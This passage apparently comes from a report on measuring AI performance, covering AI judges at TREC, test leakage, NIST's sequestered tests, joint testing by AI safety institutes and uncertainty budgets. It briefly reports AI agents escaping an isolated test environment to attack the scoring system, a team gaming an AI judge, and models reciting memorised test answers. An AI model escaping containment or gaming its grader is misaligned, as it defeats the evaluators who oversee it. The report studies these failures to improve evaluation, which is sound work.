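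Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than the errors chatbots make. An evaluator can use planted errors to detect changes in a judge, but should use real answers to estimate the sensitivity and specificity needed for a correction. Keller and colleagues list validating AI judges as an open question in AI measurement, so there is no official procedure yet.

### The dispute over search results at TREC

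Researchers who study search engines have argued for several years about whether an AI judge can replace people altogether. The dispute centres on the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where NIST has compared search systems since the early 1990s. Human assessors read the passages the systems find and grade each one's relevance to the query. These grades serve as the answer key. NIST's Ian Soboroff writes in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) that a typical task takes about six contractors two to four weeks.

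The case for AI judges rests on how well they rank systems. *UMBRELA* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and Thakur, 2024) describes an open-source tool that grades passages with GPT-4o, following a method from Microsoft's Bing. TREC used it alongside human assessors in 2024, on 77 sets of search results from 19 teams. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) found that UMBRELA ranked the systems much as people did, with a Kendall's τ of 0.89 on the main measure. People graded more strictly, but that matters little if the order is the same. Combining human assessment with UMBRELA did not bring the ranking closer to the fully human one. The study concluded that the tool could replace human assessors for comparing whole systems.

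Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, examined the same data and disagreed. Much of the agreement came from telling good systems from bad ones, which is easy. Among the top 20 systems, the two rankings ordered about a quarter of the pairs differently. Clarke and Dietz also simulated what would happen if every team used UMBRELA's own grades to reorder its results before submitting them.

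| Systems compared | τ between UMBRELA and people | τ after every system reorders its results with UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 5 | Not given | −0.40 |

Two groups of people would probably show some of this disagreement too, because the top systems are close together, people had graded only 27 queries, and reordering makes the systems even more alike. The −0.40 comes from ten pairs. The scores are stronger evidence. After the reordering, twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 under UMBRELA's grades for putting the most relevant passages first, but between 0.68 and 0.72 under human grades.

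One team had already exploited the weakness in the real contest by collecting passages from 15 search methods, having GPT-4o grade them and submitting them in order of grade. UMBRELA ranked the submission 5th, but people ranked it 28th. Soboroff argues more generally that a model that writes the answer key sets a ceiling on performance, which is why models stronger than the judge scored too low in the experiment by Kim and colleagues.

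The simulation also gives some support to the other side, because reordering results with UMBRELA generally improved them according to the human assessors too, so its grades contain real information about relevance. But developers can build the same information into their systems, and the judge then can't detect the mistakes it shares with them. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023), an early paper in the debate, presented arguments for both sides and a compromise. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) proposes using AI judges to pick out promising systems, which people would then evaluate properly.

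TREC has since used both kinds of grades. For the 2025 edition of the same task, NIST received 46 sets of results, and *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) publishes human and automatic scores side by side. The assessors had time to grade only 22 topics and each group's three highest-priority submissions. For another 2025 task, on helping readers judge the news, people wrote the grading criteria and an AI judge applied them. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) reports that the AI judge's rankings agreed with the human ones with a τ of 0.68 on one part of the task and 0.87 on the other.

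The critics have the better case when a test is meant to show which leading system is best, because UMBRELA was least reliable at ranking those systems and their teams have the most reason to exploit it. Human grades for a random sample of each leading system's results would let TREC correct the AI scores, including those of a team that had copied the judge. AI grades alone are probably good enough for screening out poor systems, where the AI and human rankings agree well.

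## Keeping test data secret and replacing it

Test questions with human-checked answers are expensive to produce, and they become less useful once developers have seen them. Suppose a system can solve 60% of a test's questions, and a random fifth of them then enter its training data with their answers. If it memorises all of those, its score rises to 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 100% = 68%, although it is no better at solving problems.

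Evaluators can keep questions secret or replace them regularly. But secrecy makes it hard for anyone else to check the answer key, and replacement makes it hard to compare new scores with old ones.

### How evaluators detect leakage

The most direct method is to write new questions of the same kind and difficulty and see whether scores fall. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) cites GSM1k, a set of new arithmetic problems modeled on the popular school-mathematics test GSM8K. Some model families did up to 8% worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while others did about as well on both.

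Matched problems take a lot of work to write, so many auditors reword the old ones instead. A model that has memorised a question, rather than learned to solve it, should do better on the original wording than on a paraphrase. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, applied this check to small Llama 2 models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. This training widened the gap between the two wordings by 18.7 points on average. Models trained only on the legitimate practice questions did not show this effect. Xiao and Cheng had to correct for paraphrases being harder, because on one test even clean models did about 21 points worse on them.

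Comparing scores on original and paraphrased questions misses much of the effect of a leak, however. Opoku and Banahene leaked the wording of 100 GSM8K problems to four models. Accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording, but also by 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen, presumably because they had learned the answers as well as the wording. An auditor comparing the two versions would see only the 6-point difference. Opoku and Banahene estimate that such a comparison misses 76% of the effect, with a 95% interval from 50% to more than 100%. The full gain in the Llama 2 experiment was therefore probably larger than 18.7 points.

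Another method is to check whether a model can recite the test. OpenAI had GPT-5 spend up to 15 turns trying to get GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce tasks from the coding test SWE-bench Verified. All three reproduced the official fix or details of the description for some tasks, and in one case Gemini needed only the task ID. This shows that the models had seen these tasks in training, but not how much this raised their scores. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning included the software version that introduced it.

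Test makers can also plant markers in a test, but only before they publish it. One kind is a canary string, a unique random string placed in every file of the test. Developers can search for it and remove those files from their training data, and a model that can complete the string has almost certainly seen it. Other markers look like ordinary questions. For example, a test maker could add ten multiple-choice questions with no right answer and choose one of the four options at random as the "key" to each. A system that has never seen this key will match it on two or three questions on average. Its chance of matching eight or more is only about 1 in 2,400, so a score that high is strong evidence of leakage.

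### Whether leakage changes rankings

If leakage helps every model equally, scores rise but the order stays the same. Xiao and Cheng found almost exactly this when they ranked 47 public models on original and paraphrased questions from four tests. The rank correlation was 0.997, and no model moved more than three places.

The paraphrased ranking is weaker evidence than a ranking on newly generated questions, because a model with an unfair advantage would keep much of it on the paraphrases. On the new questions, the correlation was still 0.972 overall, but it was 0.862 on one of the four tests. The models are also old, from the generation of Llama 3 and earlier. Opoku and Banahene audited five open models with paraphrases and found no clear sign of leakage, but in the least certain case they could not rule out an advantage of about 21 points from the original wording.

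Leakage is a bigger problem for people who rely on the score itself than for people who only want to know which model is better. A hospital that requires 90% accuracy could buy a system that really achieves 80%, even if the leaderboard ranked every system correctly.

### NIST's sequestered test

In a *sequestered test*, the data stays with the evaluator, who never releases it to developers. NIST (2026) launched a programme of such tests, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), on 27 July 2026. The process has five steps:

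1. A data provider gives NIST an unpublished dataset and a task to go with it. In return, the provider learns how well leading models do the task. At this early stage, NIST picks datasets that it expects to be easy to add and to have an impact.
2. NIST publishes a specification that describes the data, the source of the labels and the scoring, but keeps the data itself secret.
3. A developer who wants to take part signs an agreement and submits a model that works with NIST's software interface. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the institute protects models and data alike as "controlled unclassified information", a US government category for sensitive material that is not classified.
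4. NIST runs the model on the test items and calculates its score. It estimates the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the results and measuring how much the score varies between them.
5. NIST publishes the score and its uncertainty, along with the names of the model and the organisation that submitted it. NIST's *AITE Overview* also promises a general report at least once a year.

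There are three tasks so far. In the first, a system estimates the probabilities that an image made from measurements shows no quantum dot, one or two. A quantum dot is a tiny semiconductor structure that traps electrons. In the second task, the system determines from an image of DNA sequencing data whether a list of genetic variants is entirely correct. In the third, it determines whether three video frames show a public safety event.

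NIST's *AITE Test Results* lists one system, an open model from autumn 2025 identified only as "Example Model 1". Lower scores are better on all three tasks.

| Task | Test items | Source of the labels | Example Model 1, with 95% interval | Score without looking at the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | 641 images | A physics-based algorithm, checked by four experts | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) | At most 0.22, by giving each option one-third |
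| Genetic variants | 10,000 images | Several sequencing technologies, confirmed by experts | 0.561 (0.549 to 0.572) | 0.5, by guessing |
| Public safety | 3,000 sets of three frames | People who watched the scripted videos | 0.069 (0.031 to 0.104) | 1, by never raising an alarm |

The model did worse on two of the tasks than it could have done without seeing the images. On the genetic task it was reliably worse than a coin toss, which suggests a systematic cause. It may have misread the images, or some labels or instructions may be wrong. Outsiders can't look at the test items to find out.

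They can check the scoring rules, which NIST has published. The public safety score is the share of events that the system misses plus 1,980 times its false-alarm rate. One false alarm in 3,000 sets would add at least 0.66, so a score of 0.069 means the system raised none and missed about 7% of the events. The factor is so large because NIST gives a false alarm 20 times the weight of a missed event. That is odd for emergencies, and the two weights may be the wrong way round. If they were swapped, the factor would be about 5, and a score of 0.069 could include some false alarms.

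NIST's road map (2026) has four phases without fixed dates. NIST will first practise with a very small number of outside tests and models, then add more varied ones, then expand to large numbers, and then keep growing. It eventually wants hundreds of tests and a fully automatic process. For now, NIST warns against expecting similar results on other data.

### A private test run by a non-profit

ARC-AGI is the ARC Prize Foundation's series of puzzles that people can solve but that have been hard for AI systems. The second version, ARC-AGI-2, has public tasks and two hidden sets of 120 tasks each, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The foundation uses the private set to decide its competition, and only a few trusted parties have access to that set. It uses the "semi-private" set to test commercial models. These run on their developers' computers, so testing one means sending the tasks to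 the developer.

This lets the foundation test a leading model around the time of its release without the developer handing over the model's files, which AITE requires. But ARC Prize acknowledges that tasks may leak over time. It requires developers to agree not to keep the data, and it releases a new version of the test about once a year.

It also tracks the gap between public and semi-private scores. Developers can train on the public tasks, so a narrowing gap may mean that the semi-private ones have leaked too. With 120 tasks, this can only reveal large leaks, since a score of 50% has a standard uncertainty of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 120) ≈ 4.6 points. Because of the same noise, an honest entry can easily fail the foundation's rule for verifying outside entries on ARC-AGI-2, which requires the two scores to be within 3 points of each other.

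### What secrecy costs

OpenAI's engineers could find faults in SWE-bench Verified because its tasks are public, but faults in a secret test can go unnoticed for years. Three academics review ARC Prize's methods and data security, but they don't check every result.

The risk of exposure also grows with every company whose models an evaluator tests. If each of 20 companies has a 2% chance of keeping the items and training on them, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98<sup>20</sup>, or about 33%. Evaluators who refuse to take that risk may have to leave out important models. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that some evaluators withheld their private prompts from Claude Fable 5 because of Anthropic's new data-retention policy.

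Evaluators can reduce these drawbacks without publishing the whole test. If they publish a hash of every item and its answer before testing the first system, they can later prove that they didn't change the key after seeing the scores. The hashes don't show that the key was right, but they let evaluators release items a few at a time. Each year, evaluators could retire and publish a random tenth of the test. Anyone could then check those items against the hashes and look for mistakes, and the error rate would be a fair estimate for the items still hidden. A public lottery should decide which items to release, since evaluators who chose them could release only the best.

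Trusted reviewers can check test items that are still in use. They should sign a confidentiality agreement and answer the questions without seeing the answer key. More reviewers will find more mistakes, but they also make a leak more likely.

The safest way to test a hosted model is to run it on the evaluator's data in a sealed environment, where the computers have no outside connection and only the score is released. The developer then has to trust whoever runs the environment with its model. Even scores reveal something about the hidden items, because a developer who submits a hundred slightly different models and keeps the best has partly fitted that model to them. The evaluator should therefore limit the number of attempts.

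Stored test data also has to be secure against the system being tested. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) reports that in July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment in an attack that investigators concluded was aimed at the scoring system.

Angulo and colleagues argue that hiding a test blocks only one of five routes by which answers can reach a system. A model may have read the published case reports from which doctors wrote a private set of questions. It may have learned the outcome of an event it is supposed to predict. It may have practised on so many similar problems that it can follow the pattern without the reasoning the test is meant to measure. It may also find answers during the test, for example in a code repository whose history includes the later fix. This last route depends on how each evaluator sets up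 the test, so the test's maker can't rule it out in advance. Angulo and colleagues want evaluators to report on it with every score.

### Replacing a test without losing the scale

Even a well-guarded test eventually needs replacing. The new questions will be slightly easier or harder than the old ones, so the evaluator has to run both sets on the same systems and estimate the difference in difficulty. Deprez and colleagues tell producers of medical reference materials to start this comparison before the old batch runs out, and to alternate between old and new samples so that any drift in the instrument affects both equally. Evaluators of AI should likewise run both sets with the same prompts and grading software before the old set leaks.

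Suppose eight frozen models score 0, 2, 5, 5, 5, 7, 8 and 8 points lower on the new set. The average difference is 5 points and the standard deviation is 2.8, so the standard uncertainty of the average is 2.8/√8, or 1 point. The evaluator adds 5 points to later scores, so a system that scores 62% on the new set gets 67% on the old scale. The conversion is less certain for any one system, because the difference between the two sets varies from system to system. Its standard uncertainty is √(2.8² + 1²), or about 3 points.

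Each further replacement adds another link to the chain. If every link has an uncertainty of 1 point and the errors are unrelated, the uncertainty after five replacements is √5, or about 2.2 points. A system tested on the sixth set would have to score about 4.5 points higher than one tested on the first for the evaluator to be confident of any progress. If the errors are all in the same direction, they add up much faster.

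| Replacements | Accumulated uncertainty, unrelated errors | Total error if every link is 1 point too high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 3 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 5 |

Leakage can cause the errors in the last column. Models that have seen some of the old questions score too high on the old set, which makes the new set look harder than it is, so the evaluator adds too much to every later score. After five replacements, systems would seem to have improved by 5 points even if they hadn't improved. The evaluator can avoid this by using models frozen before the leak to compare the two sets.

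Comparing each new set directly with the original, as Deprez and colleagues recommend for medical materials, would keep the uncertainty near 1 point. The evaluator would have to keep the original set offline and run it only on frozen models. Once those models are too weak to answer the newer questions, the evaluator needs an intermediate link. The evaluator could also carry some old questions over into each new set as *anchor items*. An anchor item has to be equally hard for all systems of the same ability, so the evaluator must drop any that leak.

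None of these methods can link tests that differ too much. Deprez and colleagues allow their shorter comparison only if the new batch contains about as much of the measured substance as the old one. The versions of ARC-AGI differ far more, because only the third is a set of interactive games. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 97.5%, 88.3% and 30.2% on the three versions at the same setting. Adding a fixed number of points couldn't convert one version's scores into another's. New versions of this kind can still distinguish between the best current systems, but they can't show how much those systems have improved since the first version came out.

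## Comparing results between laboratories

An evaluator with a well-guarded test can still make mistakes when running it. If its software cuts off long answers, repeating the test will give the same wrong score each time. A second laboratory that runs the test with its own software may get a different score and so expose the mistake. Measurement laboratories routinely check one another through such *interlaboratory comparisons*, and several governments' AI institutes have begun to do the same.

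### How laboratories check one another

In a typical comparison, an organiser sends portions of the same material to every laboratory. The laboratories measure it without seeing one another's results, and each reports a value and its uncertainty. If one result is far from the others, the laboratory that reported it looks for the cause.

Metrologists distinguish between two kinds of agreement. *Repeatability* is how closely results agree when, in the definition from JCGM, the same people measure the same thing with the same procedure and equipment, in the same place and over a short time. *Reproducibility* is how closely they agree when the places, people and measuring systems differ. ISO (1994) notes in ISO 5725, its standard on the accuracy of measurement methods, that results usually vary more in the second case. The two are related by

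*s*<sub>R</sub>² = *s*<sub>r</sub>² + *s*<sub>L</sub>²

where *s*<sub>r</sub> is the standard deviation of one laboratory's repeated results, *s*<sub>L</sub> is the standard deviation between laboratories and *s*<sub>R</sub> is the total. Suppose a laboratory's scores on an AI test vary by 0.5 points from run to run, but the laboratories' long-run averages vary by 2 points. Scores from different laboratories then vary by √(0.5² + 2²) ≈ 2.1 points, four times as much as one laboratory could discover by rerunning the test.

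A *proficiency test* is a comparison that checks whether laboratories do their routine work well. ISO/IEC 17043 sets requirements for the organisers, and ISO 13528 covers the statistics. Eurachem's *Understanding PT performance assessment*, a leaflet from a European network of analytical chemists, explains the usual scores. The organiser first assigns a value to the material. The *z* score is a laboratory's difference from that value, divided by a standard deviation that the organiser considers acceptable. A size of up to 2 is satisfactory, and 3 or more is a failure. The *E* score uses the stated uncertainties instead:

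*E* = (*x* − *X*) / √(*U*<sub>x</sub>² + *U*<sub>X</sub>²)

Here *x* is the laboratory's result, *X* is the assigned value and the two *U*s are their expanded uncertainties. If the absolute value of *E* is above 1, the two values differ by more than their uncertainties can explain.

*E* is the pass rule for the liver powder, written as a ratio. The laboratory that narrowly passed, with 0.300 ± 0.016 mg/kg of cadmium against a certified 0.280 ± 0.014, has an *E* of 0.94. Suppose another reports 0.345 ± 0.080. Its error is more than three times as large, but its *E* is only 0.80 because its stated uncertainty is so large. The *z* score instead divides the error by a standard deviation set by the organiser. If that is 0.025, the laboratories get 0.8 and 2.6, and the second receives a warning.

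In a *key comparison*, national metrology institutes compare their best measurements, and the results support an agreement to recognise one another's certificates. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) organises some of these comparisons. Its latest kilogram comparison, in 2025, included balances that weigh an object against an electromagnetic force and a method that counts the atoms in a silicon crystal. Although the kilogram is now defined by a constant of nature, the institutes' results don't yet agree well enough for each to rely on its own. They instead use a consensus value, which BIPM calculates as the average of three comparisons, with an uncertainty of 20 µg. The current value, announced in BIPM's *Third Consensus Value of the Kilogram to be Implemented*, has been in force since 1 March 2026 and differs by 12 µg from the kilogram under the old definition.

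Key comparisons also have rules about changing a result. BIPM's rules for comparisons of length standards allow a laboratory to correct a blunder, such as a copying error, but not to make several changes, because it could then keep guessing until its result matched the others. If nobody can explain an outlier, the final report lists it.

### Three institutes test the same model

In October and November 2024, the AI safety institutes of the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore each tested Llama-3.1 405B. Meta has released this model's files, so it could serve as a frozen reference model. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), to which all three belonged, published the scores they measured on GSM8K, the school-mathematics test, and SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes questions whose answers are not in the passage.

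| Institute | GSM8K, % correct | SQuAD 2.0, F1 score | Prompt for SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (at first 89.9) | 77.5 | Basic instructions and four worked examples |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | Basic instructions, no examples |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | Detailed instructions to reason step by step, no examples |

Singapore's first GSM8K score was 6.5 points below the American one, although both institutes used the same eight worked examples in the prompt. The three teams shared their code and read the model's answers together. They found that their programs picked out the final answer in different ways and set different limits on answer length. A program that cannot find a correct answer, or cuts it off, marks it wrong. After the teams fixed these problems, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

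The Network called the new results aligned, but the British and American scores still differ by 1.6 points. There is no reference value for this model, so the two have to be compared directly, as BIPM allows when a key comparison has no suitable reference value. The Network doesn't define its "±" figures. They match the standard error for a test of 1,319 problems, the size of GSM8K: for the UK, √(0.948 × 0.052 / 1,319) is about 0.6 points. Doubling them gives the expanded uncertainties, so

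*E* = 1.6 / √(1.2² + 1.0²) ≈ 1.02

which is just over the limit. If the figures were already expanded uncertainties, *E* would be about 2.

Even on the first reading, 1.02 understates the disagreement. The standard error includes variation from the choice of test problems, but both institutes used the same problems. An unusually hard set would have lowered both scores, so it cannot explain a difference between them. The comparison should include only how much each score would vary if the institute ran the same problems again. If that variation has a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the expanded uncertainties are 0.4 each, and *E* is 1.6 / √(0.4² + 0.4²), or about 2.8. The British institute apparently used different worked examples from the other two, which may explain the disagreement.

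The teams looked for the fault because their scores differed. They would not have had that reason to look if the fault had lowered all three scores equally. Debugging until the scores match also gives laboratories the repeated guesses that BIPM's length rules forbid. However, the Network published Singapore's original score alongside the new one, and its members discussed registering their methods before testing.

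On SQuAD 2.0, the British and American scores are 9.4 points apart, and *E* is also about 9.4. The two institutes deliberately tried different prompts, so the gap does not mean that either made a mistake. One measured what the model does with basic instructions, and the other measured what it can do with more help. The standard deviation of the three institutes' scores is 4.7 points, more than ten times the stated uncertainties. A reader who saw only the American 82.7 ± 0.3 would probably expect any competent laboratory to get within a point of it.

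### Tests of AI agents

The Network's second exercise, in early 2025, tested whether chatbots that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages. The third tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email and web browsers. It had two parts, one on fraud and leaks of private information and the other on cybersecurity (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *International Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026).

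The first part used 156 tasks in English, which the institutes translated into eight other languages. In one kind of task, the agent has to post tweets from a file in which one tweet contains a password. People at the various institutes and two AI judges graded the agents' behaviour in each language. Singapore ran the main tests, so this part compared graders more than it compared laboratories.

The UK AI Security Institute's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, reports that the larger judge disagreed with the human graders on about 23% of tasks on average, and the smaller one on about 28%. The rates varied by language, from 15% to 36% for the larger judge and from 23% to 41% for the smaller. The smaller judge's developer claims support only for English, which may partly explain its worse results. Both judges were stricter than people in Mandarin, but the judges were usually more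 lenient. For example, some agents started a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question. People failed them for having started, but the judges sometimes passed them because they had not finished.

Some of this disagreement may come from the human graders, who did not always agree with one another. For instance, they had to decide whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name. Some graders were also quicker than others to mark a task as impossible to assess. The Canadian and French chapters of the report give different English pass rates for the same agent, 57.1% and 60%, perhaps because one rate excludes such tasks. The organisers did keep the AI judges' verdicts off the human graders' main sheets, as participants in the previous exercise had asked.

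The samples are too small to detect modest differences between languages. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 46% has a standard uncertainty of about 4 percentage points, and the institutes report only one run for each agent and language.

### Which settings matter

In the cybersecurity part, the British, Australian and EU teams tested two open models on puzzles in which an agent has to find a hidden piece of text, often by breaking a code or exploiting a flaw in a program. The puzzles were the 79 tasks in the Intercode test and the 40 harder ones in Cybench. The teams first agreed on a common set-up, with ten attempts at each task, and then changed one setting at a time.

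| Change | Effect on the success rate |
|---|---|
| Using Cybench instead of Intercode | By far the largest effect |
| Raising the temperature, which makes outputs more random | Model E did worse, Model F hardly changed |
| Doubling the limit on the amount of text from 2.5 to 5 million tokens | Almost none |
| Rewording the instructions | No significant effect |
| Removing one of the main tools | No significant effect |

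The summary of the findings says that temperature affected Model F, but the detailed results show that it was Model E. The same temperature did not produce the same randomness in both models, because another setting limited Model F to the 64 most likely next tokens at each step, while Model E had no such limit. Two laboratories that report only the temperature could therefore run the same model quite differently.

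These results don't necessarily contradict the 2024 pilot, which concluded that small differences in method can have a large impact. The pilot's large gaps came from errors in reading answers and from very different prompts, whereas the cybersecurity teams started from a common set-up. One rewording lowered Model F's average on Intercode from 56.5% to 50.8%, a drop nearly as large as the gap that led Singapore to look for a bug. The exercise found no significant effect, but it covered too few models and variations to rule out effects of that size.

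Repeatability was poor even when nothing changed between attempts. Model E solved 39 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts and failed them on others, and Model F did the same on 45. A laboratory that tries each task once could therefore get a noticeably different score if it repeated the test. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and hardly fell after that.

Laboratories also have to agree on how to combine the attempts. If an agent solves a task 20% of the time, its average score is 20%. But if one success in ten attempts is enough, it passes with a probability of 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or 89%. Both are legitimate measurands. The average score suits someone who needs a reliable agent, while the probability of at least one success suits someone worried about what a persistent attacker could achieve.

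### Two institutes build the same test separately

The best evidence on reproducibility comes from tests run by institutes in Korea and Singapore. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh et al., 2026) describes how the institutes agreed on 12 scenarios and each wrote its own software to run them. In one scenario, the agent has to arrange a meeting with another company and send everyone a summary of the previous meeting. The notes include a remark about possibly suing the other company, and only the agent's own side may see that remark. Both institutes tested the same three models and ran each scenario ten times per model. A fourth model played the user and judged the results.

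The table shows results for the six scenarios Singapore designed. A run is fully correct if the agent meets every criterion for doing the task, and fully safe if it meets every applicable criterion for protecting data. The *E* scores use the standard error for the number of runs.

| Model | Fully correct, Singapore's software | Fully correct, Korea's software | *E* | Fully safe, Singapore and Korea |
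|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 23 of 60 | 25 of 60 | 0.2 | 52% and 57% |
| B | 35 of 60 | 21 of 60 | 1.3 | 100% and 98% |
| C | 30 of 60 | 26 of 60 | 0.4 | 55% and 47% |

Among the models tested, Model B had the highest rate of fully correct results in Singapore and the lowest in Korea. *E* is 1.3, so chance alone is unlikely to explain this. The true *E* is probably higher, because both institutes used the same six scenarios and the standard error again includes some variation they share. The institutes agreed much more closely on safety, and both found Model B clearly the best.

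A company choosing an agent for accuracy could thus have picked a different one depending on whose software it trusted. Counting individual criteria makes the difference look smaller. Model B met 91% of the correctness criteria in Singapore and 86% in Korea, but a run fails if it misses even one criterion.

Baek and colleagues see the differences as a sign of how hard it is to reproduce results with separately built software, but they do not identify the cause of this particular difference. One possible cause is how the agent interacted with the simulated user. Singapore's software alternated between the agent and the user, while in Korea the agent had to call the user as a tool. An agent that rarely asks questions might therefore do worse in Korea. The institutes could test this by swapping only that part of their software and rerunning the scenarios.

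### The Network's advice

In July 2026 the Network, by then renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, published its first guidance. *Best Practice* (2026) is for outside evaluators who run existing tests with automatic grading. It tells them to run each item several times and to check AI judges' grades against human grades on a representative sample. It also tells them to record the model version, the company hosting it, the prompts, the settings and the exact version of their code, and to keep the full logs. These records would have helped the three institutes find the fault in Singapore's GSM8K score sooner.

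The document says that evaluators comparing models should always use the same grading but may adapt the prompt to each model to find the best it can do. If they do, they should develop the prompt on one part of the test and report the score on a separate part, typically 20% to 30% of the items. This prevents them from fitting the prompt to the questions they report, but it makes the score less precise. A score of 95% on 20% of GSM8K would have a standard uncertainty of 1.3 points, compared with 0.6 on the whole test.

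The Network also advises evaluators to check that their first results roughly match published scores, and to investigate large discrepancies. It suggests doing this on the small set of items used for early experiments, which may contain only two to five. A set that small can reveal little more than a completely broken set-up. A model that normally gets 80% will get three or fewer of five items right about a quarter of the time, so a low score is weak evidence of a fault. If evaluators look for faults only when they disagree with a developer's published score, their results will also tend to move towards that score, even if it is wrong.

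The guidance does not cover agents or the interpretation of results, so it gives no rule for deciding when two laboratories disagree. Agents will be a focus of the Network's next guidance, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

### When every laboratory is wrong

Laboratories that share a source of error, such as a faulty answer key, can agree perfectly and all be wrong. Sharing code and transcripts does not help unless somebody also checks the answers.

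The cybersecurity exercise had a fault of this kind. The instructions for one Intercode task named a file "encrypt.txt", but the file was called "encrypt.py". Seah and colleagues found that this directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. Any other laboratory using the same instructions would have had the same problem, and its score would have seemed to confirm the first. The researchers found the mistake by reading what the agents had done.

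A shared AI judge carries the same risk. In one of the Korean scenarios, an agent had to summarise reports of software problems without revealing secrets in them. It read only the titles, and the judge, which both institutes used, gave it credit for keeping the secrets safe. A human checker objected that the agent had never seen any secrets, so its ability to protect them was still untested. If a judge wrongly passes 10% of unsafe runs and the true safety rate is 60%, two laboratories that use it will both report about 64%, and *E* will be close to zero.

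In this case the judge was mostly reliable. Human checkers reviewed a tenth of the runs and agreed with it on 99.3% of the individual criteria in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's. That is far better than in the Network's third exercise, probably because the judge had to answer narrow factual questions, such as whether an email contained a password, rather than decide whether the agent had behaved safely overall. Agreement between the two institutes could not have shown that the judge was reliable, so the human checks were necessary.

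Metrologists reduce the risk of shared errors by comparing different methods. A fault in the theory of electromagnetic balances would not affect a count of atoms in a crystal, so agreement between the two is strong evidence that both are right. The Network's advice to use the same grading for every model makes scores comparable, but if every laboratory uses the same judge, the comparison cannot reveal the judge's mistakes. At least one laboratory should have a different judge or, preferably, people grade a sample of the results.

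The source of the assigned value also matters. Eurachem's leaflet allows organisers to calculate it from the participants' results or to set it independently. The first is cheaper, but if most laboratories make the same mistake, the reference will contain that mistake, and a laboratory that avoids it will look like the outlier.

For AI, an organiser could set the reference value independently by sending laboratories recorded agent runs along with the model. Experts would first grade, say, 200 recordings without seeing AI verdicts. Each laboratory would then grade the same recordings with its usual judge, and separately run the model with its own software. If a laboratory grades the recordings correctly but gets an unusual score for the model, the fault is probably in how it runs the test. If all the laboratories agree on the recordings but differ from the experts, they probably share a faulty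 judge, although the organiser should check the experts' grades too.

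## Drawing up an uncertainty budget for an AI score

The American institute's margin of ±0.3 for its SQuAD 2.0 score did not include uncertainty from the choice of prompt. To avoid such omissions, metrologists draw up an *uncertainty budget*, which lists every source of uncertainty in a result, the size of each, and how they combine. Evaluators can do much the same for an AI score.

### The method

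The *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (JCGM, 2008) gives the general rules. The first step is to write a measurement model, an equation that links the result to everything that affects it. The next is to estimate each input and its standard uncertainty. A Type A estimate comes from the scatter of repeated readings. A Type B estimate comes from any other knowledge, such as a certificate, published data or experience.

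Inputs do not all affect the result equally. If changing input *i* by one unit changes the result by *c*<sub>i</sub> units, an uncertainty of *u*<sub>i</sub> in the input contributes *c*<sub>i</sub>*u*<sub>i</sub> to the result. The combined standard uncertainty *u* is given by

*u*² = Σ(*c*<sub>i</sub>*u*<sub>i</sub>)² + 2Σ *r*<sub>ij</sub>(*c*<sub>i</sub>*u*<sub>i</sub>)(*c*<sub>j</sub>*u*<sub>j</sub>)

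where the second sum runs over all pairs of inputs and *r*<sub>ij</sub> is the correlation between their errors. If the errors are unrelated, the second sum is zero and the formula becomes the root of the sum of squares, as with the kitchen scale. Doubling *u* gives the expanded uncertainty.

### A worked budget

Suppose a system takes a test of 500 chemistry questions. An AI judge compares its answers with the key and passes 397 of them, or 79.4%. The evaluator wants to know what percentage of questions of this kind the system answers correctly in one attempt, under any reasonable test set-up. A human-checked sample has shown that the judge is 1.5 points too generous, and an audit has found that about 3% of the keys are wrong, which costs the system about 2.1 points. The measurement model is

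score = judge's pass rate + judge correction + key correction + effects of the items, the run and the set-up

= 79.4 − 1.5 + 2.1 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 80.0

The last three effects have a best estimate of zero, because the evaluator has no reason to think that these particular questions, this run or this set-up raised the score rather than lowered it. The equation still includes them because their true values are uncertain.

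| Source | Basis for the estimate | *u*, in points | *u*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item sampling | √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) | 1.8 | 3.20 |
| Run-to-run variation | Five runs, with raw scores of 79.4, 78.8, 80.0, 79.6 and 79.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Test set-up | Judgement: up to 3.5 points either way | 2.0 | 4.00 |
| Wrong keys | Audit of the answer key | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Judge correction | Human-checked sample | 1.0 | 1.00 |
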